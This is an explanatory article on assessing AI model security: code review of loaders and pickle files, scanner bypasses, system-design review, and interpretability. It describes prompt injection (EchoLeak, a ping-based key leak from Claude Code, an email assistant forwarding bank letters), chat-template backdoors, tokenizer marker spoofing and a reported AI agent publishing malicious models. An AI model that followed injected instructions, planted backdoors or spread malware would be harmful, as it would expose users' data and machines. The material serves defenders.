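# Security assessment of AI models: code review, architecture review and mechanistic interpretability

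## What an AI model consists of and what a security assessment examines

A security assessment of an AI model is a time-limited examination that finds weaknesses in the model and the system around it, rates their severity and recommends fixes. The model is a neural network, which consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Other software has to load the model, convert text into numbers for it, deliver its answers and, increasingly, act on them. The attack surface consists of all the points where an attacker can influence the model or this software, or take something from either.

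Firms that audit ordinary software also assess AI models. Trail of Bits, one such firm, says in *AI/ML Security and Safety* that it examines training data, model files, the hardware that runs the model, and agents (programs in which a model takes actions through other software). The client gets a written report that gives a severity, a difficulty and an attack scenario for each finding. The firm's two public AI reviews were short. Its March 2023 review of a file format for storing weights took two person-weeks, and its October 2023 review of YOLOv7, an image-recognition model, took four. With so little time, an assessor needs a threat model, which is a written account of what needs protection, from whom, and through which routes an attack could come.

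### The files and the code that loads them

OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b in 2025 as an open-weight language model, which means that anyone can download the weights and run them. The model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, lists three weight files of between four and five gigabytes each, a configuration file of under two kilobytes, a 28-megabyte tokenizer, a 17-kilobyte chat template and a few smaller files. Such a folder need not fully describe the computation, as the blogger jifengwu2k (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*. The configuration holds settings, and the weight files hold named arrays of numbers whose names are only conventions until some code interprets them. An assessor who has every file in the folder may therefore still lack part of what determines the model's answer.

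A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights. An attacker with write access to a company's checkpoint storage can alter the weights or replace the file, and the altered model may load and run as before. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, a guide for developers and security staff, advises treating a model as a program, because it has too many weights to check by hand and any change to them can have large effects. Stealing a public checkpoint is pointless, but a company that has trained one further on its own data has a private version, and a thief who copies those few files gets the product of that training.

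The loading code reads the configuration and builds the computational graph, the sequence of operations that the network performs on its inputs and weights. Google distinguishes the model code, which defines this graph, from the framework code, such as PyTorch, which runs it. An attacker could change either, or add operations to the graph. Some configuration files also contain entries that point to Python code for the loader to run. OSV's vulnerability record *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* describes how such an entry let an attacker's code run while vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, was loading the model, before any user had sent a request. Code that runs at this stage can steal whatever the loading process can read, such as access keys for cloud storage.

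A model that comes with its own code is not necessarily suspect. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a large model, in mid-July 2026 and then released it as open weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The loading instructions in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* include a setting that lets Python files from the repository run on the user's machine. Users can refuse this permission, but OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) records that two files in vLLM enabled the setting anyway until version 0.18.0 fixed them.

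### From a message to tokens

Before the network processes a user's message, the chat template turns the conversation into one string of text, with markers that show which parts come from the operator, the user and the model. The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or markers, and converts each token to its number.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the template is a program, with conditions and loops, that runs at every request. Most people take it for a formatting file. Anyone who edits it can insert hidden instructions into the conversation without changing the weights. Templates also change for innocent reasons. The history of gpt-oss-20b shows edits to the template after the model's release, and another to the generation settings that changed which markers make the model stop. A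 finding about a model therefore holds only for the revision of the repository that was examined. There is less to steal in a template, though it can reveal how an operator instructs the model.

The tokenizer matters for security because it separates ordinary text from the markers that structure a conversation. One user tested a proposed replacement for Kimi K3's tokenizer on 1,016 strings and found no difference in ordinary encoding. The user then tried a sentence that contained the characters of an end-of-message marker as plain text. The existing tokenizer could keep them as plain text, but the replacement turned them into the real marker, even with the option that should have prevented this. An attacker could use such a flaw to make their own text pass for part of the conversation's structure. The replacement was proposed in good faith as a convenience, and the user advised against making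 it the default.

### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a list of numbers, often several thousand long, to represent each token. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that each layer (a large model has dozens) reads and adds to. Every token position has its own residual stream.

A standard layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds a mixture of information from them, weighted by relevance. In "Ada lost her keys", attention can carry information about "Ada" to the position of "her". The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through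 a simple function and adds a contribution to the stream in proportion to the result.

Write x₀ for the starting value, and A and F for what the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add. After n layers the stream at one position holds

xₙ = x₀ + (A₁ + F₁) + (A₂ + F₂) + … + (Aₙ + Fₙ)

The network converts xₙ at the last position into a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can examine how much each part contributed to a given score, although every A and F depends on what earlier layers have added.

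The intermediate numbers in the stream and in the neurons are called activations. Weights stay the same from one request to the next, while activations change with the input. A hidden behaviour is therefore always present in the weights but may not show in the activations until an input triggers it.

Model designs vary. *Kimi K3*, for example, describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter Moonshot AI model built on Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Methods developed on the standard transformer may need adapting to work on this model.

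### The server, the tools and the permissions

An inference server keeps the model in memory and answers requests. It can be started with a single vLLM command, given in Red Hat's *gpt-oss-20b*, a page for the software company's copy of the OpenAI model. The command also downloads the model. However, vLLM's *Security*, the developers' guide, says that the server's access key protects only some of its network addresses. Anyone who can reach the others can use them without the key, including addresses for running the model, pausing it and, in some configurations, updating its weights. An attacker could change the model in memory without altering the stored checkpoint, so a later check of the file would not detect the change. The guide recommends placing a gateway in front of the server that lets through only the addresses the operator has chosen.

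Attackers can also try to steal other users' text. vLLM reuses stored computation when two prompts begin the same way, so the matching prompt gets its first token sooner. On a shared server, an attacker can guess the start of someone else's prompt and test the guess by timing the reply. The guide cites research in which eight tokens were enough to tell a match from a miss almost perfectly. Operators can prevent this by giving each customer a secret value that keeps their stored computation separate from other customers', though this slows the system somewhat.

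A tool is a function that the model can call, for example to search the web or send an email, and permissions determine what the tool is allowed to access. vLLM offers an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written Python code in a container, which is a partly isolated environment. The container has no network isolation by default, so the code may be able to reach internal services. An attacker can misuse a model's tools without altering any files, by using text to steer the model. The permissions limit what the attacker can then steal or change.

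*Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that filters every message to its support chatbot and scans every answer. An attacker with access to the knowledge base adds a document containing hidden instructions. The chatbot retrieves the document when a user asks an ordinary question, and follows the instructions. The team had overlooked a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust.

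### Two meanings of "architecture"

Machine-learning researchers use "architecture" to mean the network's computational graph, which covers how many layers it has, what each computes and how they connect. Security engineers use the word to mean the design of a whole system, including the data, tools, users and permissions around the model. The terms "computational graph" and "system architecture" distinguish the two meanings. An architecture review in a security assessment has to cover both. The assessor checks the computational graph for operations that should not be there, and examines the system architecture to determine what happens if the model misbehaves for any reason.

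### Backdoors, poisoning, injection and theft

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only in response to a chosen input or condition, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless a request mentions a certain project, in which case it leaves out the password check. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the label the attacker wants.

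Poisoning means tampering with how a model is made. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. For example, some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains on such a list and replace the pages. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the weights, for example by offering a doctored checkpoint for download. Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, but it can also just make a model worse. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning, as the altered chat template shows.

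Prompt injection is an attack through text that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who might type a request to ignore the operator's rules. In the indirect form, a third party places the text where the model will read it. Bahmad cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025. An email with hidden instructions could cause the assistant to send out a victim's data without the victim clicking on anything.

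Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights. In the simplest case, an intruder downloads a private checkpoint from a company's storage. Someone who can only send queries may still learn about a model from its answers, which NIST calls model extraction. NIST cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who used this method on commercial language models to recover the width of the network and one layer of weights, a small part of the whole model.

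### Three reviews and four views

How much an assessor can do depends on their access to the model. White-box access includes the weights and activations, while black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs. NIST uses the same terms for attackers and calls the cases in between "gray-box". Attackers and assessors both have white-box access to an open-weight model. When a model is available only through a company's interface, an outside assessor usually has black-box access unless the company grants more.

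Code review examines the software that loads and runs the model, as well as the files this software interprets. The assessor looks for ways a downloaded file or a request could make the machine do something the operator did not intend. The two vLLM flaws in the OSV records are typical of what code review finds.

Architecture review examines the system's design. The assessor draws a diagram of the system, marks the trust boundaries and works out what damage an attacker could do by controlling each part. For the neural network itself, the assessor compares its computational graph with the one the developer describes. Architecture review should find weak points such as the unprotected server addresses and the support chatbot's document store.

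Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. In a security assessment, assessors use it to look for planted or dangerous behaviour in the weights and activations. One of its simpler tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect whether some piece of information or state is present. NIST lists interpretability among the proposed approaches to finding backdoors. It is the newest of the three reviews and the only one that examines the learned weights.

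There are four main views on where an assessor should look first or what inspection can achieve. One is that the code should come first, because a malicious file can take over a machine before the model produces any output. Another is that the assessor should start with the system design, because it determines how much harm a misbehaving model can do. A third gives priority to the weights, because they can contain a backdoor even when the code and design are sound. The fourth is that no inspection can establish that a model is safe. Someone can hold this view along with any of the others, and still has to decide what to inspect.

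## The case for starting with the code

Software-security assessors point out that the programs around a model have the same kinds of bugs as other software. An attacker can exploit these bugs without knowing any machine learning, and the damage can extend well beyond the model's behavior, for example to other computers.

Reviewing the code first also helps protect the assessor's own machine. Studying the weights usually requires loading them, and loading an untrusted checkpoint can give an attacker control of that machine.

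### How a pickle file runs code

To save a model, a Python program turns the objects that hold it in memory into bytes. Loading the model turns the bytes back into objects, which is called deserialization. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, which PyTorch uses for its checkpoints. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is in effect a small program. A part of Python called the Pickle Machine carries out the file's instructions, known as opcodes, in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the most recent item first.

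A benign checkpoint loads roughly as follows. The GLOBAL opcode names a Python function, such as one that rebuilds an array of weights. Python imports the function and puts it on the stack. The next opcodes add the function's arguments, such as the name of the file that holds the weights. The REDUCE opcode then calls the function with those arguments and leaves the result on the stack. When the instructions end, the object on top of the stack is the loaded model.

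The pickle format does not restrict which function a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. Python runs the command while loading the file, with the permissions of whoever opened it and before the model has received any input. The file can then load a working model, so the victim may notice nothing. Pickle is designed to work this way, and researchers have warned about it publicly since 2011.

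### What safetensors changes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a file cannot make the loader run one. Developers who switch lose pickle's ability to store almost any Python object.

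Many developers have not switched from pickle to safetensors. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. About a fifth had only pickle files. Others keep an old pickle file next to the safetensors version, so an assessor has to check which file the loading code opens.

A safe weight format also does not help if the loader runs Python files that come with the model, as the loading instructions for Kimi K3 allow through the trust_remote_code setting. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts research by the security firm JFrog on a November 2026 case in which an AI agent published a fake Llama model to steal passwords and keys. If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, the model's configuration file made the loader run the attacker's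 Python code before reading any weights. The first machine compromised was the one that had made the model, and the agent's own keys leaked. The same account later uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face's checks raised no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

An assessor should therefore search the code for every place that enables the setting. Asking the operator how they configured it is not enough, since vLLM once overrode the user's choice.

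### What four engineer-weeks found in YOLOv7

Trail of Bits chose to review YOLOv7 because many companies use it, although it began as an academic project. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes the work in two stages. Two consultants built a threat model between 30 May and 2 June 2023, and two others reviewed the code from 7 to 16 June. Each stage took two engineer-weeks.

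The first pair read the academic papers and the documentation. They listed every kind of data that enters or leaves the system and drew its path from the public internet through training to a deployed server. They also named six possible attackers, from a user who submits images to a contributor who controls part of the source code. From this they derived attack scenarios, grouped by whether the attack compromised the dataset, the host machine or the YOLOv7 process.

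The second pair used these scenarios to decide what to read closely. In one, an attacker puts executable code into a configuration file, so the reviewers read the function that parses configuration files. In several others, an attacker tampers with a dataset, so they read the functions that download datasets. They also followed outside input through the main scripts and the inference-server code. They had less time for the logging and plotting functions, which were not the focus of any scenario.

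Both choices uncovered vulnerabilities. The parser passed text from the configuration file to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. Users think of such a file as a list of settings and often download it from strangers along with a model. If a dataset was missing, the download function fetched and unpacked whatever the configuration file pointed to, or ran a command given there.

The reviewers combined manual reading with static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. Semgrep searches for patterns that match a rule, and Trail of Bits has written its own rules for common misuses of machine-learning software. GitHub's CodeQL runs queries over a database built from the code. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* credits the firm's Semgrep rules with finding one security issue, the use of pickle, and CodeQL with finding code-quality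 issues such as unused variables. Most of the other findings presumably came from people reading the code. The tools scan all the code quickly, but a person has to work out whether an outsider can reach a suspicious line.

There were twelve findings. All five high-severity ones could let an attacker run code:

- YOLOv7 stored and loaded models as pickle files.
- The configuration parser called eval.
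- A pretrained weights file could carry its own configuration, which reached the same eval call.
- Some functions built shell commands (text commands to the operating system) from file paths and other outside text.
- Others did so through a different Python function, in more than a dozen places.

The two medium-severity findings were that malformed images could crash the inference-server code and that the export process could change the model's behaviour. The four low-severity findings were unencrypted download links, a weak check on web addresses, no size limit when unpacking archives, and a crash with certain image sizes. The last finding, which was informational, was that the project had no unit tests. Crighton and colleagues believe that tests would have prevented several of the other problems.

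Trail of Bits also gave all five high-severity findings a difficulty rating of "high", which means that an attacker needs privileged access, complex technical knowledge or some further weakness. To exploit the pickle flaw, the attacker has to get a malicious file to the victim. This is easier than the rating suggests, because people in this field routinely download models and configuration files from third parties. Trail of Bits concluded that YOLOv7 was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as autonomous vehicles.

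Crighton and colleagues had the full source code for their review but did not have time to examine every model component in detail, and they could not establish that the code computed the network described in the papers. They say that each implementation should ideally be compared with the paper that specifies it. They rated the arithmetic "weak" because it was poorly documented, untested and prone to mixing number types.

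### A model that changed when exported

The export flaw is the finding closest to the model's own behaviour. YOLOv7 used a PyTorch feature called tracing to prepare models for deployment. Tracing runs the model once on an example input, records the operations and saves the recording as the exported model. This works if every input goes through the same operations, but it can fail if the code contains a condition that depends on the input.

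Suppose a function f returns x when x is zero or more, and −x when x is negative. If the example input is 3, the recording contains only the instruction "return x". The exported function g is then correct for every positive number, but g(−3) is −3 while f(−3) is 3. Tests that use only positive numbers won't reveal the difference.

YOLOv7's models contained such conditions. Trail of Bits found an input on which the original and traced versions gave different results, using a PyTorch checker that runs both on the same inputs and compares them. The code also traced the model after saving and reloading it, which suppressed some of PyTorch's warnings.

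An attacker could exploit the gap by publishing a model that behaves well in its original form but maliciously once exported. Tests on the original would not reveal the malicious behavior. Trail of Bits demonstrated the difference in outputs but not a working backdoor. An assessor should therefore test the exported model that will run, and compare it with the original on inputs that take different paths through the code. Crighton and colleagues recommended replacing tracing with a newer PyTorch function that minimizes such differences.

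### The safetensors audit

Trail of Bits had reviewed the safetensors library a few months earlier, from 20 to 24 March 2023, for the AI research group EleutherAI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings, none of them high severity. Three were medium, three low and three informational, and one had no rating. The contrast with YOLOv7 is unsurprising, because the library does one narrow job and is written mainly in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

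The most notable finding was that the library accepted extra data after the last array. An attacker could use this to make a file that one program would read as a harmless safetensors model and another as a backdoored model in a different format. The auditors demonstrated this with their own report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive of four such files. A related problem was that if the header listed the same name twice, some programs would keep the first entry and others the last, so they could load different weights from the same file. An assessor who inspects a model with one program and deploys it with another could therefore miss what the second program loads.

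The project's own code could directly run an attacker's commands in only one place, a script that converted old checkpoints to safetensors. The script opened them with unrestricted pickle, so people could be attacked while converting their files to the safe format. The auditors gave this finding no severity rating because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers.

On 26 April, Trail of Bits checked the fixes and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end. A resolved finding could still leave some risk, however. For the conversion script, Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt. It also tried to ban empty arrays, but had to reverse the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

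The YOLOv7 review, by contrast, shows that findings are of little use if nobody is responsible for acting on them. Trail of Bits contacted the maintainers several times from May 2023 onwards and never got an answer, and the flaws were still there when the firm published its findings in November.

### A flaw copied from server to server

A company that loads only safetensors model files may still use pickle elsewhere. In 2024, the security vendor Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack used pickle for messages between programs. Llama Stack accepted these messages over the network without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server, whatever model it was serving. Scanning the model files would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the server's code.

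Oligo then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from project to project, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and found thousands of connections of this type open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, though Oligo does not say how many of the thousands were vulnerable.

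Developers responded in different ways. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format, in October 2024, and Modular made a similar change in June 2025. NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on messages, and vLLM switched its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. When Oligo published the full story in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the original flaw in Meta's software, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10, so judgements of severity can differ even when a bug is well understood.

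ShadowMQ is an encouraging case for code review because once assessors know the pattern, they can search for it in any project in minutes. It also shows that a server's clean record is weak evidence of its security if the team has copied code from another server.

### Safe loading and its limits

PyTorch has a setting called weights_only that limits a pickle file to a short list of permitted functions. In 2023 Trail of Bits recommended it as a short-term remedy for YOLOv7, and PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw, made public in April 2025, that let an attacker run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the setting on. The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* credits the discovery to Ji'an Zhou, who points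 out that people had turned the setting on to avoid exactly this danger. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. Moving to a format such as safetensors, as Trail of Bits advised for the long term, would have avoided it.

Version 2.6 also made the restricted mode the default, but many models do not work with it. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that would not load in this mode. Some libraries turn the mode off for all their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so because its models need functions outside the permitted list. Its users have to rely on Hugging Face's scanner, which labelled one popular Flair model suspicious. The researchers had to read the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless.

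The scanners PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and ModelScan read a model file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Fickling, a Trail of Bits tool, checks functions against a list of permitted ones. ModelTracer loads the file and monitors the resulting system calls. Kellas and colleagues tested some of these tools on 84 malicious and 252 clean models. They also tested their own loader, PickleBall, which derives a list of permitted functions for each library from its source code. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) ran a larger test on 3,000 clean models and 3,000 that they had made malicious with new attacks designed to evade scanners.

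| Tool | Malicious missed, of 84 (Kellas and colleagues) | Clean rejected, of 252 | Malicious missed, of 3,000 (Pradhan and colleagues) | Clean rejected, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | not tested | not tested | 3,000 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 3,000 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| Fickling | not tested | not tested | 0 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch restricted loader | 0 | 95 | 961 | 54 |
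| PickleBall | 0 | 51 | not tested | not tested |

PickleScan and ModelScan missed every attack in the larger test, but they are still useful against known attacks. When Pradhan and colleagues ran them on 85 malicious models from an existing collection, mostly gathered from Hugging Face, each caught 84. They fail against attackers who have studied how they work. Fickling caught every attack, but it also flagged 94% of the clean models, so its warnings did little to distinguish malicious models from clean ones.

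The restricted loader's false-positive rate depends heavily on the sample. It wrongly rejected 38% of clean models in the test by Kellas and colleagues, which included libraries with unusual object types, but only 2% in the test by Pradhan and colleagues, which used popular text-generation models. All 961 of its misses came from a single attack, which changed the code behind a permitted name by tampering with the Python environment around the file. Existing scanners do not check for this attack.

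Scanners also have bugs. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three ways to get a malicious file past PickleScan. In two, the scanner failed on a file that PyTorch would still load, because the two programs read it differently. In the third, PickleScan gave a dangerous import a milder label because the name did not exactly match its list. The maintainers fixed all three within about two months. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* reports four other flaws, and Rapid7 lists another bypass, with a 2026 identifier, that affects versions before 1.0.3. An assessor should treat a scan that stops with an error as a failure, because the scanner has not cleared the file.

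JFrog nevertheless defends lists of dangerous functions, as long as a research team keeps them current. It argues that strict lists of permitted functions slow developers down and tempt them to turn the protection off. JFrog has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a scanner that depends on such a team, but the flair case supports its point about developers. PickleBall was designed to avoid this dilemma. It blocked every malicious model in its test but also rejected a fifth of the clean ones, and Kellas and colleagues accept that an attacker might find a way to combine the functions it permits into an attack.

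### How many malicious models there are

Counts of malicious models vary widely because they measure different things. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, out of 4.47 million model versions scanned by April 2025. The company flags anything that can run code, whatever its intent, so the figure measures exposure more than actual attacks. JFrog describes a harmless test model that carried an "unsafe" label. Pradhan and colleagues cite an earlier scan that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000, or roughly one in 8,400.

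When so few models are malicious, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan caught 89% of the malicious models and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would catch about 81 of the 91 malicious models among the 760,000 and wrongly flag about 48,000 clean ones, so only about one warning in 600 would be genuine. The real rates would differ, since not all of those models are pickle files, but someone still has to look at what the flagged code does.

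Attackers also hide malware in formats other than pickle. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. They were in GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers. In the main campaign, the attacker appended a Windows remote-control program to the model file, after the last array, and later changed the chat template so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. Someone had to run that command for the program to work, so the download count does not measure infections.

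The hiding place was the same kind of gap that Trail of Bits found in safetensors in 2023. The safetensors library now rejects files with anything after the last array. An assessor can make the same check on a GGUF file by comparing its length with the length its contents account for.

### Can clean code run a malicious model?

A model can be unsafe even if its code has no flaws, which is the main objection to reviewing only the code. If a developer fixed every flaw described above, the software would load the checkpoint and run the intended operations correctly, but it would also run any backdoor that someone had trained into the weights. Safetensors protects the computer from malicious code in the checkpoint file but doesn't change how the weights make the model behave.

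The YOLOv7 review ran into this limit in several scenarios involving poisoned training data. Encrypted downloads and better URL checks protect against an attacker between the source and the user, but not against a source that publishes poisoned data. Reading the code would not show whether the model had learned from that data.

Defenders of code review reply that its findings are unusually easy to verify. An assessor can point to a line, supply an input that triggers the fault and propose a change, and the developer can repeat the test before and after the fix. Trail of Bits, for example, used an input on which the original and traced versions of a YOLOv7 model gave different outputs to show that tracing had altered the model. This is a good reason to review the code early, while the review takes little work and before anyone loads the model. It does not answer the objection, since a fault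 in the weights remains even when every line of code is correct.

Removing a dangerous feature is also a stronger fix than scanning for its misuse. Meta's switch from pickle to JSON removed the message format's ability to call functions, so nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden functions. PickleScan's maintainers have had to repair their scanner repeatedly, and researchers may find more ways around it. An assessor who finds pickle in a product should therefore recommend replacing it wherever possible, and treat a scanner as a temporary measure for models that can't yet be converted to another format.

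## The case for starting with the system design

Code can be correct and still run a backdoored model. An assessor who starts with the system design therefore assumes that the model will misbehave at some point and asks what an attacker could reach through it. That depends on the tools, permissions and software around the model, which the operator can change without retraining it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system checks each request to open a file or use the network and refuses those that break its rules, so security doesn't depend on the program behaving correctly. The paper recommends the same arrangement for agents, in which a component outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks every action against a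 written policy before it happens. The check works the same way whether a forbidden request came from an injected instruction, a mistake or a backdoor.

The case for distrusting the model rests largely on how often attackers have beaten defences inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. By tailoring their methods to each defence, Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper also cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker hijacked it 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. The higher figure matters because an attacker may be able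 to send a hundred emails and needs only one to work, though later models may do better.

The position paper also examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds that in all of them, private data or untrusted text went somewhere it shouldn't have. In at least six, the agent also had more access than its task required. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran ping, a command that tests a network connection, without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address that ping looked up. A reviewer could find this flaw by listing every command that contacts another machine, without studying the model.

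### The steps of an architecture review

Consider an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, can search its owner's mailbox and can send mail. An assessor would review its design in six steps:

1. List the assets, meaning whatever an attacker might want to steal, change or disrupt. Here they include the private messages, the contacts and the ability to send mail in the owner's name.
2. Draw the data flows. A message goes from the sender to the mailbox and through a reading tool into the model's input. The model's output goes to the owner or to a tool. Side routes belong in the drawing too, such as notes that the assistant keeps between sessions and images that the mail program loads from links.
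3. Mark the trust boundaries. One lies between the stranger's message and the model's input, and another between the model's output and the tools.
4. Enumerate the threats. At each boundary, ask what someone who controls the less trusted side could do to the other.
5. Rank the threats by the harm they would cause and the difficulty of carrying them out. If a stranger can obtain the owner's mail by sending one message, that threat belongs near the top.
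6. Choose a control for each serious threat, and check that it would still hold if the model did exactly what the attacker wanted.

Trail of Bits spent half of its YOLOv7 review on this kind of work. With a language model, the hardest part is usually deciding how far to trust the model.

### Models as threat actors

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, proposes a method called "models as threat actors". The reviewer treats the model as a hostile user and asks whether the operator would give such a user the same access. The reviewer therefore assumes that attackers can see everything the model can read and use every function it can call.

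Suppose a bank's model compares financial records and can read several customers' accounts, while the ordinary website shows customers only their own. Under this method, the difference in access is a finding even if nobody has written a prompt that exploits it. The remedy is to give the model only the rights of the customer it is serving and to enforce them with standard access controls.

Under this method, what nccdavid calls "soft" controls count for little. One control places a secret marker in the model's instructions and blocks any reply that lacks it. Another uses a second model to watch the first. Both can stop some attacks, but they raise many false alarms and a determined attacker can get around them. Even strict limits on the output may not be enough. A service that only labels users' jokes "funny" or "unfunny" can still leak its hidden instructions, because an attacker can use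 the two labels as yes and no to recover the text letter by letter.

Instead, nccdavid recommends dividing the work between two models. The first takes requests from the user and can act on them. The second summarises untrusted text, such as product reviews, and has no access to private data or sensitive functions. The first model never receives the summary. It leaves a placeholder in its reply, and ordinary code inserts the summary just before the user sees the reply. A malicious review can then distort the text on the screen but cannot trigger an action.

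In Trail of Bits' *Holistic ML Threat Models*, Travers criticises the common practice of writing an ordinary threat model and then adding attacks on the model, such as prompt injection. This disconnects the model from the system and from its safety and privacy requirements, so reviewers miss critical risks and the controls for them. In the email assistant, an entry for "prompt injection" on a separate list would not show that the component that reads strangers' messages can also send mail, a combination that may be unsafe even if either ability alone is acceptable.

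### What the frameworks ask a reviewer to do

Several organisations publish frameworks that help reviewers list threats. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) published an architectural risk analysis of language models in January 2024. It describes 81 risks, organised mainly by component, and identifies the ten most important. The reviewer goes through the design part by part and checks whether each risk applies and what the designers did about it. When presenting the analysis, McGraw highlighted 23 risks in "black box" foundation models, the large general models on which others build. A team that rents such a model usually can't fix these risks, so the reviewer has to raise them with the supplier or design around them.

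ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, starts with the attacker. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version listed 15 tactics, which are attackers' goals, and 66 techniques for achieving them. It also began to grade techniques by the evidence behind them, so a reviewer can tell a laboratory result from something better established. The reviewer combines techniques into a path through the system and looks for steps that many attacks share. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find the chokepoints that attackers rely on. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), values the shared vocabulary because it has seen teams without one overlook risks or treat them as a checklist exercise.

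OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a Top 10 checklist of common risks in language-model applications and a longer verification standard with requirements for the reviewer to test. Bahmad links the standard's chapters to specific checks, for example that documents retrieved for one customer never come from another customer's store. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is aimed at the organisation and uses the headings govern, map, measure and manage. A reviewer using it asks who is responsible for a risk and how they track it.

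For a short assessment, BIML's analysis and ATLAS are probably the most useful, because they direct attention to a particular component or path. The OWASP list is a good check for omissions. The NIST framework matters when findings have no owner, as happened with YOLOv7. But most of the serious findings depend on a diagram of the particular system, which no framework can supply.

### An injected instruction in the email assistant

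Suppose the owner asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. One message comes from an attacker and includes an instruction to find the latest letter from the owner's bank and forward it to an outside address.

The message first crosses from the internet into the mailbox. It contains no malware, so the mail filter lets it through. The reading tool then copies the text into the model's input, in the same sequence of tokens as the owner's request, and the model processes the text as if it were part of that request. Next, the model calls the search tool to find the bank's letter. The tool returns it because the assistant acts with the owner's permissions, and the owner may read their own mail. Finally, the model calls the sending tool, and the letter leaves the system.

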